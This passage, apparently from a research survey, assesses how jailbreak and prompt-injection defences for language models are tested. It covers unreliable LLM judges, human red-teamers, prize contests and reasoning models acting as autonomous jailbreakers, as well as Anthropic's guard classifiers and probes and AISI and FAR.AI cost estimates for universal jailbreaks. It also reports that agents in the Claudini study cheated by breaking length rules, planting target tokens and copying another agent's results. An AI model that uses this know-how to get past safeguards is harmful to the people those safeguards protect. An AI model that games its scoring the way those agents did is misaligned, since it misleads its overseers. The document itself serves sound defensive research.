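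Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, and a harmless goal may be easier to reach than theft. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how often attacks on Google's products succeed. It does show that a score of zero can last only until a better attacker appears, even for a model that resisted nearly all earlier attacks.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Some researchers argue that weak testing is only part of the difficulty. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contend that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than it was for image classifiers. Two of them, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

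A successful jailbreak is harder to recognise than a wrong label, because the answer must be harmful and harm has no formal definition. Non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Some "successes" are trivial, such as getting the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker already has.

An attacker's inputs to a chatbot have no natural limit. The chatbot should refuse a dangerous request however it is worded, even when the attacker uses role play, a long conversation or strings of nonsense. Designers therefore cannot state precisely which inputs they are defending against, and automated searches cover only a small part of them.

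Prompt injection is easier to measure because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or made the payment. But this check requires a realistic simulated environment, which takes a lot of work to build.

Closed models are also hard to re-test because companies update them without notice. Outsiders often cannot repeat an earlier experiment because the version it used is no longer available.

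### Judges that make mistakes

Researchers usually ask another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable these judges are on answers produced by attacks. It ran several attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. People then rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or higher counting as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437 answers, or 22%.

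Four other judges then rated a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between judges did not help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

The study left out every answer the first judge had labelled safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so its results do not show that judges do no better than chance across all answers. But the difficult answers matter most, because researchers count an attack as successful as soon as the judge flags one answer.

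Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false success after 1,000 harmless answers is 63%. Best-of-N, which changes a prompt at random until a version works, can make up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

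An attack can also learn to exploit its scoring method. In the re-test of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but did not show a real weakness. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported successes by hand to exclude such cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear sign that answers became more harmful as attacks progressed, even for the version of GCG that uses a judge's score as its objective. Some of that version's reported advantage over standard GCG may therefore come from judge errors.

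Tests overestimate a defence when the attacks are weak and underestimate it when the judge flags harmless answers, and these errors may not cancel out. The AgentDojo results therefore deserve more trust than most jailbreak success rates, because a program checks what the agent did.

### Is there progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position. One is that slower progress is acceptable because researchers have finally moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that attacks on real systems are valuable when the danger is clear, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, as small pixel changes were for images.

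Rando and colleagues also dispute the claim that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. In response to the view that several imperfect safeguards may make failures rare enough, they agree that such systems protect users, but worry that complicated and secret safeguards keep outsiders from finding the remaining weaknesses.

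The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues first argued in early 2025 that this is true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved. Later results only partly support their argument. SecPO made measurable progress on prompt injection by cutting the success rate of the same strong attack from 78.8% to 8.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon resists attackers that regularly defeat older models. But neither result shows how well models withstand the worst case, and progress on jailbreaks is harder to measure because measuring it depends on judges.

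Schwinn and colleagues, writing at the same time, mostly agreed about the problems but were more hopeful about solutions. They proposed using open models, public leaderboards and tests that a simple program can score, such as whether a model uses a slur. They also pointed out that a second model can read a chatbot's answer and block it if it is harmful, an advantage that image classifiers lacked because a wrong label gives no sign that it is wrong.

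They expected few outside re-tests of language-model defences, because the models are expensive to run and automated attacks are weak. That prediction proved wrong within the year, when *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested such defences. Their concern about cost was still reasonable, because many of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can afford such tests.

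*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven real attacks on agents and argues that established security principles could have prevented them. It recommends enforcing security outside the model, as CaMeL does. This avoids having to define every bad input, but someone still has to decide which actions to allow. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that some of these decisions require a language model, and that designers should give that model a narrow question and keep untrusted text away from it.

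### What a convincing test would contain

In a good test, the attackers first confirm that their attacks work on the undefended model. They should then learn exactly how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. The test should include both human and automated attacks, with the best available model running the automated ones. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to start by trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might be weak.

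A report on a re-test should show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, the success rate with a hundred attempts would have been about 99%. Some scenarios were therefore probably much harder to attack than others, a difference that a single average would not show.

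*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, lists other details that belong beside the success rate:

- how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, and how many harmless requests it refuses;
- how often the judge agrees with people;
- how much time or computation the defence adds;
- which version of the model the testers used.

Testers of systems such as CaMeL also need tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, because an attacker has a real chance of succeeding in those tasks. If untrusted text can never affect the agent's plan, a perfect score follows from the design and adds no new evidence.

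Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the attack. Many teams withhold their attack programs for fear of misuse, and Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack they could download and run. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against a protected Gemini model, while a version of their own attack succeeded in 6 of them with at most 25 queries. A defence designer without the resources to build a strong attack may therefore have only weak ones to test against.

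## Human, automated and AI-agent attackers compared

Simple programs find much stronger attacks on image classifiers than people can, but in 2025 skilled people were still the strongest attackers of language models. AI models can now do some of the work of both people and programs, by prompting a chatbot repeatedly over a long conversation until it complies and by writing and improving the programs that search for attacks. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the testers say which kind of attacker produced it.

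People are bad at attacking images because they cannot see what the network responds to. A program can use a single gradient calculation to find a damaging combination of thousands of tiny changes that nobody could find by retouching the picture.

Gradients are much less useful for attacking text than images, because tokens cannot change a little at a time. People already know how to rephrase a request or invent a pretext, and they can use a refusal to work out what to try next. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people as a group beat the automated search.

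### Skilled people against chatbot defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks. The goal was to get four defended versions of Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench.

For each request, one person had 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window to get the model to answer. If the model answered only part of the request, a second person started from scratch. A third person tried if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then checked the successes the reviewers had approved. It could remove successes but not add any, so the human figures in the table are probably slightly too low.

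| Attacker | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the six programs | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Best single program | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |

DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. CYGNET is a closed model, and its 0% comes from its designers' own tests, which may have used different settings.

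Two of the automated attacks, including GCG, could use the models' gradients, while people saw only the replies. People still did better against every defence. CYGNET seemed safer than circuit breakers in automated tests, but people broke CYGNET more often than they broke circuit breakers.

The red-teamers adapted to each defence, while the automated attacks ran with the benchmark's default settings. One red-teamer had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and came up with a different one that worked.

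Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not compare people and programs on equal terms. Each program had to succeed with a single message, but about 92% of the people's successes took more than one. The results therefore don't show how much of the people's advantage came from being human and how much came from having a conversation. They do show that the defences' near-zero scores did not apply to ordinary use, in which anyone can send a second message.

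The same team tested RMU, a training method meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The red-teamers, who were not biologists, spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the six programs' combined rate.

Successful human attacks on the HarmBench requests took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and one 30-minute attempt at each of the 240 requests would take up to 120 hours. Li and colleagues say that human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than automated ones, which is probably why most designers test their defences only with programs.

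### Public contests

A contest with prizes can recruit far more people than a research team can hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 leading models. The 44 scenarios included getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records and a sales agent to overcharge for insulin.

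More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and they made every model break its rules on every kind of behaviour tested. The paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives 12.7%. By this measure, instructions hidden in data that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

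The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. Because the attacks were chosen for having already worked, these rates do not measure how quickly a newcomer would succeed. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

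Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, which an attacker could reuse just by inserting a new harmful task, succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

A follow-up contest suggests that attacks seldom carry over in the other direction. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, did not work on any of the closed models.

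In the 2025 contest, a model's general ability had little connection to its robustness. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Leading models still differ greatly in robustness. According to *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

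Contest success rates depend on the rules as well as on the models. Participants in 2025 could earn prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first, so many had a reason to look for easy targets. A thief who wants one company's data would spend the time on that company's systems, even if others were easier to attack.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A language model can also hold the conversation, which removes most of the cost of human attackers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models, which plan in private before they write, try to jailbreak nine target models. In each conversation, the attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful goals, then talked to the target for ten turns without further help. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5,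 where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target, but the judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own scores for 100 replies.

The study's reported success rate of 97.14% is the share of goals (68 of 70) for which at least one reply received the maximum score. There were 360 replies per goal, from 36 conversations that paired each of four attackers with each of nine targets, so the rate is not the chance that a single conversation succeeds. The share of replies with the maximum score ranged from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime.

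The table breaks the result down by attacker and by target. Each figure still pools several conversations per goal.

| Conversations counted | Goals with at least one maximum score |
|---|---|
| All attackers, all targets | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 attacking all nine targets | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini attacking all nine targets | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking all nine targets | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B attacking all nine targets | 12.9% |
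| All four attackers against DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| All four attackers against GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| All four attackers against o4-mini | 34.3% |
| All four attackers against Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Attack success therefore depends heavily on the target model. In 280 conversations with Claude 4 Sonnet, four attackers reached the maximum score on only two goals.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack. When the researchers sent the requests directly, the targets' average scores were all below 0.6. When DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, was the attacker on ten of the goals, only 4 of 900 replies received the maximum score. But this result comes from a single non-reasoning model. Reasoning was not sufficient either, since Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the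 jailbreak.

Much of the skill also came from people. The attackers did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions included suggestions for persuading the target and handling refusals, and the attackers mostly followed them. An expert still had to write down what works, but only once, and anyone with those instructions could then run thousands of conversations.

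Adding a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned towards harm, cut the number of replies with the maximum score to 5 out of 900. Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would block. They do not report telling the attacker about it, so this was not an adaptive test.

### Agents that break image defences

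Attacking an image defence requires a different skill, writing code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do what researchers had done by hand when they re-tested image defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 simpler versions of published defences from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that stay within the usual limit on how much each may change. The agent has broken the defence if the network's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

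General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 real implementations it got through at each step when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Write code that runs the defended network on an image and returns its answer (31).
2. Make that code differentiable, so that it yields gradients (22).
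3. Use the gradients for a one-step attack, to check that they point in a useful direction (13).
4. Extend this to PGD (11).

The agent therefore broke about 21% of the real implementations. It broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The exercises use similar defences in tidier code, so much of the difficulty with the real implementations lay in the programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. The agents also had trouble with the attack itself, and never found the right way around a defence that masked its gradients.

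In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the implementations and 87% of the exercises. Even a perfect attacker would probably not reach 100%, because the best adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack. Breaking an implementation also does not prove that the defence itself is ineffective, since some implementations are simplified or may have poor settings.

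These scores are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. Even when they were recorded, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a designer could have afforded to run the agent on every new idea.

### Agents that improve the attacks themselves

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write general attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. The researchers collected 33 published methods for finding adversarial suffixes, most of them descendants of GCG, and gave an agent their code and results. Claude Opus 4.6 ran most of the experiments, repeating this loop:

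1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Propose a new method and write it as a program.
3. Run the program on a graphics processor with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the result, add the method to the collection and start again.

The score was the token-forcing loss, so the agent never wrote an attack string by hand. It rewrote the search that produces the strings.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI that reasons about whether a message is safe. The suffix had to make it skip this reasoning and approve a harmful request. The agent developed its methods on one request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about weapons of mass destruction. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of these, while the methods from two 100-round runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

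The older methods reached a lower loss on the request used for development but did worse on the new ones. The agents' advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers report, for each run, the variant that did best on the 40 test requests. With so few requests, either percentage could also be off by more than ten points. But two runs with different final algorithms both beat the older methods by a wide margin, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

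In the second experiment, the agent had to make three small open models output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search lowers the loss. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a standard program for this, running 100 trials for each method. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

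The researchers then tried the resulting algorithms on MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. None had been developed on that model or on prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output one particular word on 50 new tasks. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the agent's best algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned earlier methods. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, also designed an algorithm that reached 100%.

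The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. The table shows the lowest loss they reached on the random tokens with one of the three models.

| Starting material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 published methods | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG only, with internet access | 2.12 | 6.03 |

Neither agent beat the best tuned published method, which reached 1.70, when starting from GCG alone. Claude Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

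Most of the progress came from recombining known techniques. An early success combined a trick for rescaling gradients inside the network with a method that gradually turns mixtures of tokens into single tokens. The best algorithm of the run came from a later combination, as one of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a long period without improvement. *Claudini* suggests that the experimental setup may have limited originality, because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs and not from smaller experiments.

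The agents also cheated when they ran out of real improvements. In one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points, which lowered the reported loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could place the target tokens in the starting text, and the researchers had to exclude that result. In another run, it copied from a second agent working on the same machines, and they had to restart the run from an earlier point. Automated attackers therefore still need people to check their results.

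### Should every defence face such a test?

*Claudini* argues that attacks developed by agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that nobody should trust a defence that fails it. Designers often lack the time, skill or motivation to build strong attacks against their own defences, and an agent can do much of this work. Tuning alone lowered the loss of the strongest published method from 3.78 at its default settings to 1.70, so many earlier tests probably used attacks well below their full strength.

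The proposal is limited by its need for gradients. A developer can give an agent access to a model's weights, but outsiders cannot attack a closed model this way. The experiments also used a proxy for real attacks, measuring whether a model could be forced to output one word. That goal is much easier to define than stealing a file through an agent, and a system such as CaMeL may prevent the theft even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The loss did not reward natural-looking text, so a filter for garbled input might stop some of the suffixes.

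Agents can attack without gradients too. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and wrote plain-language attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50% to 60%. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated such tests for ten defences. Five of them had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacks got past all of these except Progent, which checks tool calls against fixed rules.

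But an automated attacker that works on one model may be weak against another. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks, so the paper left it out of its adaptive tests. It notes that a real test of this setting would need stronger attacks. In this case, surviving AutoDojo would have been very weak evidence that a defence was robust.

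Low-cost automated attackers help whoever uses them first. A developer who runs them before releasing a model can find and repair weaknesses that would once have required a team of specialists. After release, attackers can run the same programs, and *Claudini* makes its own public. The paper predicts little serious misuse, because the attacks need access to a model's weights and are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

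Passing the test once is also not enough, because attackers keep improving. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test whenever a better agent appears and update the defence, but no one can recall open weights that attackers have already downloaded.

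## Evidence from deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot or a spam filter should assume that somebody can find a way to attack the system. It needs to know how much an attack costs, how often it works, and how much the defence harms honest users. Suppose a fraud works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs 5 cents. A success then costs $50 on average, so the fraud is profitable if each success brings in $100. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in 5,000 raises the cost to $250 and makes the fraud unprofitable, although the attack still exists. The defence may still not be worth using if it turns away too many genuine customers.

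Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published all these kinds of figures for one defence, its guard classifiers. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Separate checks on prompts and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to monitor conversations with Claude. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold.

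The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each topic, and the developers then add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new training examples.

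Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of a jailbreak defense and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best participant got six answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Many of the highest-scoring answers earned points by being long, and were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

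A partial jailbreak is much less useful for a long project. If a project needs ten detailed answers and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation but present it only as an illustration, because it assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult.

The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked 95% of a large set of prepared jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone. The long human test was run on the early version, so the evidence for the practical one comes from a static attack set. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty on the first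 generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

The software around a classifier can also fail. One reported attack seemed at first to have beaten the early version completely, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

The original design could miss attacks because its classifiers read the prompt and the answer separately, and each can look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more compute than the original design, so they looked for ways to reduce the computation.

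Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost of running the exchange classifier partly by using a two-stage cascade. A small model checks every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small model can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. Suppose the small model costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on 10% of traffic. The cascade then costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much per conversation as the large model alone. Combined with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the classifier's total cost by a factor of 5.4.

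The final system replaces the small model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activations. If ψ is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and σ converts the result to a probability. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs very little extra work. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion.

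Training the probe is difficult because each label describes a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's loss by exp(z), where z is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens. In a conversation of just two tokens, with z = −3 and z = 3, the first would get about 0.25% of the weight. The harmless opening of a dangerous conversation therefore barely affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large loss.

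The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The combination worked better on recorded jailbreaks than either classifier alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same jailbreaks they tested it on, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

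| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Computation clearly fell by a large amount, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but two or fewer about one time in five. At the same rate, the final system's test would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and took 30 hours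 to find its one high-risk vulnerability. But the protected model, the questions and the prizes changed between some of the tests, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic also chose the questions, paid the attackers and graded the answers, so these tests are a developer's evaluation of its own product. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though only with substantial effort.

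### The cost to honest users

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of exchanges. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. At these rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to 5,000 refusals rather than 38,000.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% came from about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it measured a version trained on a different list of forbidden topics. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer training, it refused 0.073% of traffic, or 7,300 exchanges in 10 million. The final system refuses 5,000 in 10 million, about a third fewer. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer than the final system.

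Some of the refused requests may really be dangerous, but serious attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges came from real attackers and the system refused all 100, 4,900 of the 5,000 refusals would still affect other people.

Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations, and that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may therefore meet refusals much more often than the average user.

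### Outside measurements of attack effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks leading models with their developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

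Jailbreaks have become slower to find, at least for some models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading systems released six months apart by trying to get each to answer questions about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". The report does not name the two models or say that they came from the same developer, so part of the difference may be between companies rather than generations.

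According to AISI, jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find, even on the same model. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models from other developers. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any guard classifiers. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards and much less on how capable the model is.

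Results from 2026 show the same unevenness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. The study combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

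| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which stresses that it does not certify the two stronger models as secure. The figure is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who keeps trying random combinations with FAR.AI's own software. The study excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies, so its attacks were in effect a very large static set. It also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The ranking is still informative because all four models faced the same attacks and the differences between their results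 are very large.

An adaptive attack can cost far less than these estimates. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. These prices cover running the attack but not the months of research behind it. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The attack sent hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered so many warnings would probably have lost access. Both companies have since added protections against the attack.

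The estimates of $330 and $14,000 do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and different versions of their safeguards. The cost of an attack also depends on the method used, so a new method can lower it suddenly.

AISI has published more safeguard research since then, but none of the posts its red team had listed by late November 2026 announces a newer measurement of expert hours. Independent testing before release has also become less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September 2026 that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch. It also reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test their next models before sharing them with AISI.

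### What real attackers do

Criminals seem to use much simpler methods than researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing sites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined some of the others, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

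This sample could have missed the most successful attacks, because it included only pages on which the detector was uncertain and left out any that it confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Gradient attacks may not be worth the trouble against deployed systems. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers aim to block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries. Attackers don't see the result immediately, so they may not learn which change helped. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

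*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders cannot see and which are not built to answer outsiders' queries, but its evidence about real attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues. An attacker without gradients can still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who runs a search like GCG but tries random changes. Random swaps also worked surprisingly well against language models.

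In physical attacks on cameras, the altered object also has to fool the system from many angles and in different light. In slides for a 2024 talk, Hammel showed an altered image of a stop sign that a classifier labelled as a 50 speed limit with 99.9% confidence. When Hammel photographed the altered image with a phone, the classifier again labelled it as a stop sign, with 97.6% confidence. Larger stickers survive such changes better, but people can see them. Hammel's single demonstration on one classifier does not establish how often a determined attacker could succeed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) considered it unclear how the usual tests, which count correctly classified altered images, apply to vision systems in real use.

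Prompt injection suits ordinary criminals much better than attacks that need gradients or special equipment, because it only requires placing text where an agent will read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents, which show that the danger is practical. A success rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

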